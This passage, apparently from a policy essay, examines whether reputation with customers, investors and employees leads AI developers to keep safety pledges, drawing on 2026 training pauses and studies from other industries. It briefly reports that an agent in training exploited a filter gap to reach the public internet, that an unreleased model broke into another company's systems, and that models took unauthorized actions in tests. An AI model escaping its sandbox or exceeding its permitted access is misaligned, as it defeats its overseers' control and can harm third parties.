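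The same candor gives observers some reason to trust Anthropic's statements about its present conduct, such as those in its Risk Reports, because telling the public that it would not make a sacrifice alone was against the company's short-term interest. Its promises to make large sacrifices in the future deserve less confidence than before. Other developers' pause pledges also deserve less confidence, since many people had thought Anthropic was the company most likely to keep one.

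Anthropic's chief executive has since made a new statement of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could at least argue about whether a model had reached a threshold in the old policy, but they cannot check whether the company's leaders have changed their minds, so this promise has almost no detection gap.

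### Three pauses between August and November

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it would pause any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Chinese news agency 财联社, *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？*, 2026).

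Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Some of this work had resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

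The second halt followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It would resume this work once it had confirmed that the gap was repaired and tested the system further.

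OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as usual. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the halt ended on 1 October.

Anthropic's delay was longer but covered less. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Other research continued.

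| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Pretraining of its next frontier model |
| How long | Two weeks for some work, longer for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | A break-in by one of its models, and signs that Astra might be Critical | An agent's escape onto the internet | A higher standard of security and alignment |
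| Stated condition for resuming | Stricter safeguards and monitoring | A confirmed repair and more testing | None beyond the January date in the announcement |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

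Both assessments can be right. Anthropic could lose a lot of business if a six-week delay to one training run lets a competitor release a better model first. But its researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so dangerous AI arrives only two to three days later. The lost business matters more for judging whether Anthropic will accept losses for the sake of safety. Whether the delay makes people safer depends more on those two to three days and on any improvement in security and alignment that the delay allows.

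Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, which it describes as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The promise sounds less demanding than the delay but could therefore achieve more, though only if Anthropic keeps it when progress is fastest and waiting requires the greatest sacrifice.

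Some critics consider both measures far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving towards a cliff in fog. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Why the companies paused

The incident is enough to explain OpenAI's September halt, without assuming that the company was protecting a reputation for keeping pledges. OpenAI wrote that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Once that turned out to be false, continuing to train would have meant relying on a failed control. The company also made resuming conditional on fixing the fault. Fear of bad publicity may have made it more careful.

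The 7 August notice concerned Astra's capabilities and followed the pattern of an if-then commitment. It is the best evidence from 2026 that a published framework can make a developer pause.

The pause is still limited evidence, because OpenAI had just seen one of its models attack another company and might have stopped the work without any framework. Read narrowly, Karnofsky's prediction is also consistent with the pause, since he doubted only that a company would slow down by a significant amount. A developer willing to pause for two weeks may still refuse to pause for six months.

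A headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) paired the August slowdown with Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. A company that expects new rules may pause to show that it does not need them, or to influence what they require. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers and government intervention to control the pace of AI.

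Anthropic's motives are harder to determine. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. But 刘 notes that Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions during safety tests in July, and that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by both companies' models in August. Together, these events could have changed the company's view of its risks even if no single one prompted the delay.

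Anthropic probably chose the delay partly to influence legislation. Amodei announced it in an essay proposing five principles for a federal law, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic will observe alone. This is consistent with the case for dropping the pause pledge, since the company is willing to wait longer if its rivals have to wait too.

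A desire to sell shares at a good price is a weaker explanation for the November announcement. Anthropic had already listed on the stock market at $83 a share, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, so the announcement came too late to raise the offering price. It could still have been meant to please current shareholders, but delaying a product would be an odd way to do that unless they thought the delay made a disaster or harsh regulation less likely.

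A reputation for keeping pledges cannot directly explain the delay either, because Anthropic had no pledge to keep. It may have wanted to repair its standing after February. A voluntary sacrifice would be a sensible way to do that, and an audience would learn more from it than from another promise. Amodei also believes that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy those practices, so he has a commercial reason to make them visible.

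There is also good evidence of sincere concern for safety. Amodei had argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, and moving more than 100 specialists to other work is expensive. But Anthropic does not always put safety first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the company sometimes sacrifices its near-term interests to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

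A more mundane possibility is that there was little to pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use its computers for the next stage of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a public deception. 刘 reports that some people raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI in August, wondering whether companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders could hardly detect.

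Better records could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Response to an incident | The decision soon follows the incident, and work resumes when the specific fault is fixed |
| Keeping a published pledge | Internal documents cite the framework's threshold, and the company also pauses when a model reaches it without an incident |
| Repairing or building a wider reputation | Managers discuss how recruits, customers or the press will react, and unpublicized pauses are rarer or shorter |
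| Expected regulation | The company's restraint follows the progress of bills and weakens when they fail |
| Raising money | Restraint clusters before share sales, and the company presents it to investors as a reason to buy |
| Sincere concern | The company also accepts costly delays that no outsider will learn about |
| An ordinary gap or a failed run | Schedules from before the decision show the same gap, or test results show a poor model |

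Almost all of this evidence is inside the companies. Public announcements are a biased sample because they omit pauses that companies took quietly, which would be strong evidence of sincere concern. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help if their access covered past training schedules and computing use. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a run had been due to start in November without revealing anything about the model.

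Anthropic's delay will be easier to judge in January. The company said it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. Safety will be a convincing explanation if Anthropic publishes that standard and either shows that it has met it or extends the delay. If pretraining begins in January without any such account, outsiders will be unable to tell whether the company delayed for safety or revised its schedule for other reasons.

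## Market evidence on customers and investors

Economists have studied for decades how misconduct affects a company's reputation, mostly in finance and manufacturing. AI developers have a much shorter record, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in late 2026. The older studies suggest that companies lose more when they harm the people they trade with than when they harm others. Many safety pledges, however, mainly protect people who have no dealings with the developer.

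### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed the value of a company's shares. Researchers first use earlier data to work out how the shares usually move with the market. They then compare the actual return around the news with the return that this relationship predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market falls by 1 percent on the day newspapers report that a company misled its customers. The shares should fall by 1.2 percent. If they fall by 4 percent, the abnormal return is −2.8 percent, a loss of $1.4 billion for a company worth $50 billion. If investors expect the company to pay $500 million in fines and compensation, the remaining $900 million is the estimated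 reputational penalty.

Investors may sell because they expect customers to leave, suppliers to demand stricter terms or lenders to charge more, even if they don't disapprove of what the company did. The estimate therefore combines the reactions of several audiences, as far as investors can predict them. It can also include losses unrelated to reputation, such as lost profits from a practice the company has to stop.

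### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental laws. The companies' share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. The economists concluded that the losses came mostly from legal penalties rather than reputational damage.

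The asset manager Mirova summarizes the paper in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the economists knew the penalties for 148. The first report of an allegation reduced a company's share value by an average of 1.69 percent, and formal charges reduced it by 1.58 percent. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, legal penalties accounted for about four fifths of the loss, and the remaining fifth was too small to distinguish from zero. The same economists had earlier attributed more than 90 percent of companies' losses from committing fraud to reputation, and fraud usually harms people who deal with the company.

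*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the environmental result and repeated the analysis with newer cases. In those cases, share prices fell by less than in the older ones, and the reputational part of the fall was still insignificant.

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) found that share prices of listed American companies between 1980 and 2009 fell after news of environmentally irresponsible conduct and rose after news of responsible conduct. The falls are consistent with the other studies, which also found falls and attributed most of them to expected penalties. The rises are harder to explain by fines, and suggest that shareholders saw some commercial benefit in good conduct.

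*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides the best comparison of harm to customers with harm to outsiders. Between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the penalty on the same day, whereas in the United States this information often comes out over several years.

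Armour and colleagues started with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases where the news had leaked, the regulator had not stated the amount of compensation, the company had changed owners, or other important news came out at the same time. That left 40 cases, for which they measured returns from the day before the announcement to the day after.

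| Average, as a percentage of the company's market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The first group includes companies that sold unsuitable financial products, published misleading advertisements or told their shareholders important news too late. The second includes banks with weak controls against money laundering and firms that failed to report their trades properly. Companies in the second group paid larger fines on average (0.19 percent of their value, against 0.13 percent for the first group), but investors did not mark their shares down. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41 percent, about nine times the average fine, or five times the average fine and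 compensation combined.

Lost profits from banned practices probably do not explain this. Among the companies that harmed customers or investors, those whose misconduct had clearly raised their profits did not lose more than the rest.

Fourteen cases are too few to show that harming third parties costs a company nothing. Given how much the results varied, the true average could plausibly be from a 1.8 percent loss to a 2.7 percent gain. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, and the much larger environmental sample supports the same conclusion.

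In a column for the website VoxEU, economists argue that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harming third parties, because the market does not. A voluntary pledge has no legal penalty of its own that a regulator could increase.

### A shared name in the chemical industry

Reputation can also fail as an incentive when the public judges a whole industry together. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the standing of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one company and the industry.

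The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the program's requirements. A member of its board described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

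In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program's members became cleaner. They used the emissions that factories must report to the US government, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of its size and type. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members, rising to 160 by 1996.

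Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress even if the program had caused none of it.

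The evidence that members did worse than nonmembers is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Or nonmembers may have improved because the program drew attention to them.

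Under the formal condition for keeping a pledge, a company has much less reason to keep it when it shares a name with others. In the earlier example, where a bad signal follows 30 percent of breaches and 10 percent of kept pledges, a company judged on its own record will keep its pledge at a cost of up to 4.9. Suppose instead that ten companies share a name, and the public stops trusting all of them after a bad signal about any one. Even if all ten keep their pledges, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one bad signal in a round. One company's breach raises that chance only to 73 percent. The highest cost a company will bear to protect the shared reputation falls to 0.9.

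King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with the American nuclear power industry's program, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The nuclear program had fewer members and could turn to a government regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down after the industry disclosed its poor assessment of the plant. They suggest that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose sanctions.

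Responsible Care later moved in that direction. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the program now had a mandatory security component with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that a federal study partly credited his and Lenox's research with improving the program.

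The joint AI pledges made at the White House and in Seoul have the same weakness as the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program, because a careless company that signs gets some of the same credit as a careful one. But far fewer companies signed the AI pledges, most of them are household names, and researchers publish a separate score for each. This kind of free-riding should be less of a problem for a safety framework that carries only one company's name.

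### What an AI customer stands to lose

A business that buys access to an AI model wants it to work reliably and keep the business's data secret. The customer may lose money if the developer breaks a promise about either, but bears only a tiny share of the expected harm if the developer breaks a promise to protect the public from a rare catastrophe. The next table applies the evidence from other industries to several kinds of promise. The last column contains predictions, since nobody has measured these reactions for AI.

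| Promise | Who would bear most of the harm from a breach | Likely reaction of customers who learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep customers' data secure | Customers | Strong |
| Report a model's faults honestly | Customers and the people they serve | Fairly strong |
| Protect model weights from theft | People whom the thieves then attack | Weak, unless customers fear for their own data |
| Prevent help with biological weapons | The public | Weak, and some customers may dislike strict filters |
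| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | The public | Weak, and some may welcome getting the model sooner |

A pause pledge is unusual because keeping it burdens customers as well as the developer. Customers have to wait for a better model or buy one from a competitor. A customer with no interest in safety should therefore prefer a developer without such a pledge.

Harm to outsiders can still worry customers if it exposes a weakness that might affect them later. When one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the immediate victim was another company, but a bank using OpenAI's agents could reasonably have asked whether they might do the same on its own network. The distinction between customers and third parties is less clear for a product that acts by itself than for a factory that pollutes a river.

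Even the penalty for harming customers may be too small to slow a race. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, a penalty would have to reduce a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.7 percent to offset each month it gained by hurrying. British companies that harmed customers or investors lost an average of 2.31 percent of their share value, which would offset about 26 days. Those losses followed an official finding. If a breach had only a 30 percent chance of being discovered, the expected loss would be 0.7 percent, which would offset about eight days. This comparison is rough because share values are not quite the same as the payoffs in Gan's model.

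### The Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's sales

In the clearest case of a large customer punishing an AI developer over safety, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for trying to limit how its models were used. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a defense contract of its own in early 2026.

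Consumers' reactions to these events are poor evidence about safety pledges. Someone who canceled ChatGPT and subscribed to Claude at that time may have objected to autonomous weapons, feared surveillance, disliked the administration or admired a company for holding out against a powerful customer. Only the last of these motives resembles rewarding a developer for keeping its word. A defense contract also doesn't by itself break a promise to test models or to pause.

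Anthropic's own sales are hard to interpret because it withdrew its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, at about the time of the dispute. If, hypothetically, the dispute had brought Anthropic 8 percent more customers and the withdrawal had driven away 3 percent, its customer base would have grown by about 5 percent, and an observer might have concluded that nobody minded the withdrawal.

Customers had little direct reason to mind, since their data was no less secure without the pledge. A less immediate concern is that they might have wondered whether Anthropic would drop other promises that did affect them.

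Anthropic's later revenue shows no obvious penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. He considers this growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards and offers several explanations, including users' dislike of some versions of its Opus model, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, problems with data retention on its Fable model, and possibly the season. He does not mention the pledge. Data retention is the explanation closest to a question of trust, but it concerns customers' own information.

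Fast growth does not rule out a penalty. If 5 percent of Anthropic's customers had left for good in the spring, its revenue would have been 5 percent lower in both quarters and the growth rate would still have been 45 percent. The loss would have been about $900 million in the third quarter alone. Detecting it would require records of individual customers, ideally with their reasons for leaving.

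Surveys of business buyers could help, but only if they distinguish between different meanings of "safety". A purchasing manager who ranks safety highly may be thinking about leaked documents or bad advice to clients, and may never have read a safety framework. A more useful survey would ask how much extra the business would pay for the same model from a developer with a pause pledge.

Customers can withdraw something that developers value, and most small ones act on what they currently believe instead of bargaining over the future. They are much weaker on the other two of the four tests for an audience, because few would notice a breach of a promise about weight security or internal use, and most would lose little by ignoring it. In the simulations where users rewarded safe developers, unsafe products harmed their own users, and the evidence from other industries is also most encouraging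 in such cases.

Unlike smaller customers, large businesses can pay specialists to examine a developer's record and can write a promise into a contract. But they may have built their own products around a particular model, which makes leaving slow and expensive. Such a customer might respond to a broken promise by demanding a lower price instead of leaving.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also listed its dispute with the Pentagon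 and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risks to the business.

The length of a risk disclosure alone shows little about what investors care about. A company that sells shares has a strong legal motive to mention every danger it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. An ordinary prospectus exists to help people price a share, so harm to the public is relevant mainly when it could reduce the company's profits.

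One of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing is that its positions on AI safety could become a commercial liability by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This was a realistic concern after the Pentagon's response. Part of the trust premium could be negative for a developer whose government dislikes its safety policies.

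Mowshowitz read the filing as Anthropic's attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would welcome outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for shares in a developer that makes such sacrifices, it would have had good reason to advertise them. Its reticence is modest evidence that it expected no such reward, although lawyers may have objected to promises that the company might later have to defend in court.

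Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model without waiting for its rivals. The delay would have surprised new shareholders who had read the filing as Mowshowitz did.

Shareholders could do little to change Anthropic's conduct through their votes. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

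This structure makes it hard for investors to remove managers who break a safety pledge or to force managers to break one. Its effect on safety pledges therefore depends on whether the founders and trustees want to keep them more than shareholders do.

Investors can still refuse to buy new shares, but Anthropic was in no hurry to sell more. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so it may need investors' money later. Until then, a lower share price would hurt Anthropic mainly by reducing the value of employees' shares and of any shares it uses to buy other companies.

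Some of Anthropic's largest backers are also unlikely to be the kind of investors who, in reputation theory, best deter a company from breaking its promises. The registration statement describes the holders of one class of nonvoting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". If Anthropic broke a promise, such a partner might prefer to negotiate better terms rather than sell its shares.

### Looking for safety news in share prices

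Now that Anthropic has a share price, researchers can in principle measure how investors respond to its safety decisions. The delay announced on 30 November would make a poor event study, however. Armour and colleagues used 260 trading days to establish how each share normally moved, and Anthropic had far fewer because it had filed its prospectus only five weeks before the announcement. Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law in the essay announcing the delay, so a change in the share price could have been a response to those.

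Researchers also learn little from a single event when a share is volatile. If Anthropic's shares typically move by 3 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, random movements over three days have a standard deviation of about 5.2 percent. A researcher could then be confident of an effect only if the abnormal return exceeded about 10 percent. To have a good chance of detecting an average loss of 2.31 percent, the size found in Britain, the researcher would need about 40 comparable events. AI developers together have far fewer than 40 officially confirmed breaches of safety pledges.

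The problem is worse for a company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other businesses. For a company worth $3 trillion, an ordinary daily movement of 1 percent is $30 billion, which could hide the effect of even a serious loss of trust in one AI product. In the British cases, larger companies also tended to suffer a smaller reputational loss relative to their size, although this did not hold in every version of the analysis.

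Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future value, implied that Anthropic was worth about 4 percent less after news of its slower revenue growth in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the fall was that small because people already knew that its models had been losing ground to competitors. Even so, it was larger than the average loss to British companies for mistreating their customers. An investor comparing the two would pay more attention to the quality of the next model than to the wording of a safety framework.

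Researchers could learn more by pooling AI incidents across many listed companies, both those that build AI and those that use it. They would have to sort the incidents by who was harmed and subtract expected legal costs, as in the environmental studies. They would also have to separate product failures from broken promises, because a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers may reduce its developer's share price even if the developer never promised anything about accuracy.

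Investors who own shares in most large companies have a further reason to care, because they bear some of the harm that one company does to others. If a model stolen from an AI developer made a cyberattack possible, an index fund could lose more on its other holdings than it gains from owning the developer. This gives the fund a reason to press the developer to protect its model weights, but the developer's share price would not show this, because it reflects only the developer's own prospects.

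A falling share price after a pause would be just as easy to misread. If Anthropic extends its delay beyond January, its shares may fall because investors expect it to lose sales to a rival with a newer model, even if they also expect customers to trust it more. To measure the value of that trust, a researcher would have to estimate the lost sales separately and check whether the shares fell by less than those losses alone would justify.

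## Evidence from employees

Employees are much better placed than customers or investors to notice a broken safety pledge. They run the tests, use the unreleased models and know how much computing power their team receives. Their skills are scarce, and some took the job because of the company's promises about safety. When researchers resign, the developer's work slows and a rival may hire them, so many resignations could delay the model for which the developer broke its pledge.

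### Reasons to stay and keep quiet

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, or become the researcher's property, over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, although a rival may offer to replace them. Vested shares also discourage criticism, because a scandal lowers their value. If an employee with $5 million of shares reveals a breach that lowers the company's value by 2.31 percent, the average loss among British firms that harmed customers or investors, the employee loses about $115,000. The employee may also lose the job, face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement and struggle to find similar work.

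Some employees keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues. Others stay because they expect a less careful person to replace them, and the formal condition gives some support to their reasoning. Suppose trust is worth 10 a round, the discount factor is 0.9 and everyone sees a breach, but only a fifth of the staff, weighted by the value of their work, would leave over it. Their threat to leave can support a pledge that costs up to 1.8. Once they have left, nobody remaining would resign over the next breach, so the limit falls to zero.

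Employees can be very powerful when they act together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days. But they were defending their chief executive, and a planned sale of their shares was at risk. So many employees are unlikely to unite over a pledge to secure model weights, since most of them don't work on security.

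### Departures and gag clauses in 2024

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are the best-documented case of staff leaving after a company fell short of a specific promise. Jan Leike, who had complained about computing power, and several other people working on safety left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024).

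OpenAI responded to the departures within weeks by creating a Safety and Security Committee led partly by Altman, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. The departures evidently embarrassed the company enough for it to respond publicly, but a committee costs far less than the promised compute.

The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, in an agreement that also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman then apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Anthropic had used similar secret terms in some severance agreements. After Oliver Habryka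 drew attention to them in July 2024, the company said it would not enforce them.

Under such terms, outsiders cannot tell whether former employees are silent because they have nothing to report or because they are afraid to report it. The next table gives estimates of how much fear of speaking could weaken a pledge. The estimates assume that 25 people, roughly the size of the Superalignment team's remaining staff, know about a breach, that each decides independently whether to reveal it, and that nobody makes a false accusation. They also assume, as before, that other evidence produces a bad signal 30 percent of the time after a breach and 10 percent of the time after compliance.

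| Chance that each person speaks out (percent) | Chance that at least one does (percent) | Highest supportable cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 22 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 6.9 |

Even when each person is unlikely to speak out, a group of insiders can make a breach much riskier for the developer. Their decisions are not independent, since one resignation may encourage others, or everyone may wait for somebody else to go first. Mistaken accusations also reduce the benefit. If some employee wrongly accused a compliant developer 10 percent of the time, the limit in the last row would fall from 6.9 to 5.6.

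In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, let staff criticize them openly, and set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

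The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Those protections may also not cover employees who report a broken voluntary pledge, since breaking one may not be illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help managers fix a problem, but customers and investors won't learn about it unless somebody publishes the result.

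Telling the board can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said OpenAI warned him for sharing a memo about its security with the board after a major incident. By his account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company later told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI also accused him of leaking a document he had shared with outside researchers. The company denied that it fired him for raising concerns.

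### Letters and resignations since 2025

In 2025, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking California's attorney general to keep the company under the control of its nonprofit parent. They saw the company's attempt to escape that control as a "palpable threat" to its mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The letter concerned a specific commitment, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. But nonprofit status has legal force, and the company had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the outcome is weak evidence of what staff can achieve when a promise is purely voluntary.

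The largest collective statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The statement attributes companies' reluctance to slow down alone to competitive pressure and does not allege that anyone broke a promise.

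Senior executives were among the signatories, so the statement was hardly a threat to leave. It may instead have worked by persuading the companies' leaders. In September, Anthropic's chief executive titled his essay on slowing AI development *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and two months later both companies proposed ways to limit the pace. Staff can influence a developer by changing its leaders' minds, without imposing any penalty on it.

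Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)). US lawmakers called for new rules within days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). In October, the speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

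Coxon's warning was a strong signal about the race, but it revealed little about whether either company had kept a particular pledge. The Associated Press account in Fortune mentions no specific promise that either had broken. The warning also gave neither company much reason to be more careful than the other, because Coxon criticized both and lawmakers proposed rules for all developers. Bernie Sanders, for example, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, which would stop companies whether or not they had kept their pledges. Companies that share a bad reputation have less to gain from their own good conduct, as in the chemical industry after Bhopal.

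A company can also remove the people most likely to notice a breach. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganization while declaring its work everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's repeated reorganizations invite comparison with this pattern. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when the team's leader resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web.

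The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of its work on cyber, biological and other risks all reported to its head of safety (The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026)). Such a change could improve oversight by placing specialists closer to the people building models, but it could also leave fewer employees with a full view of whether the company is following its safety framework.

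### The October 2026 dismissals

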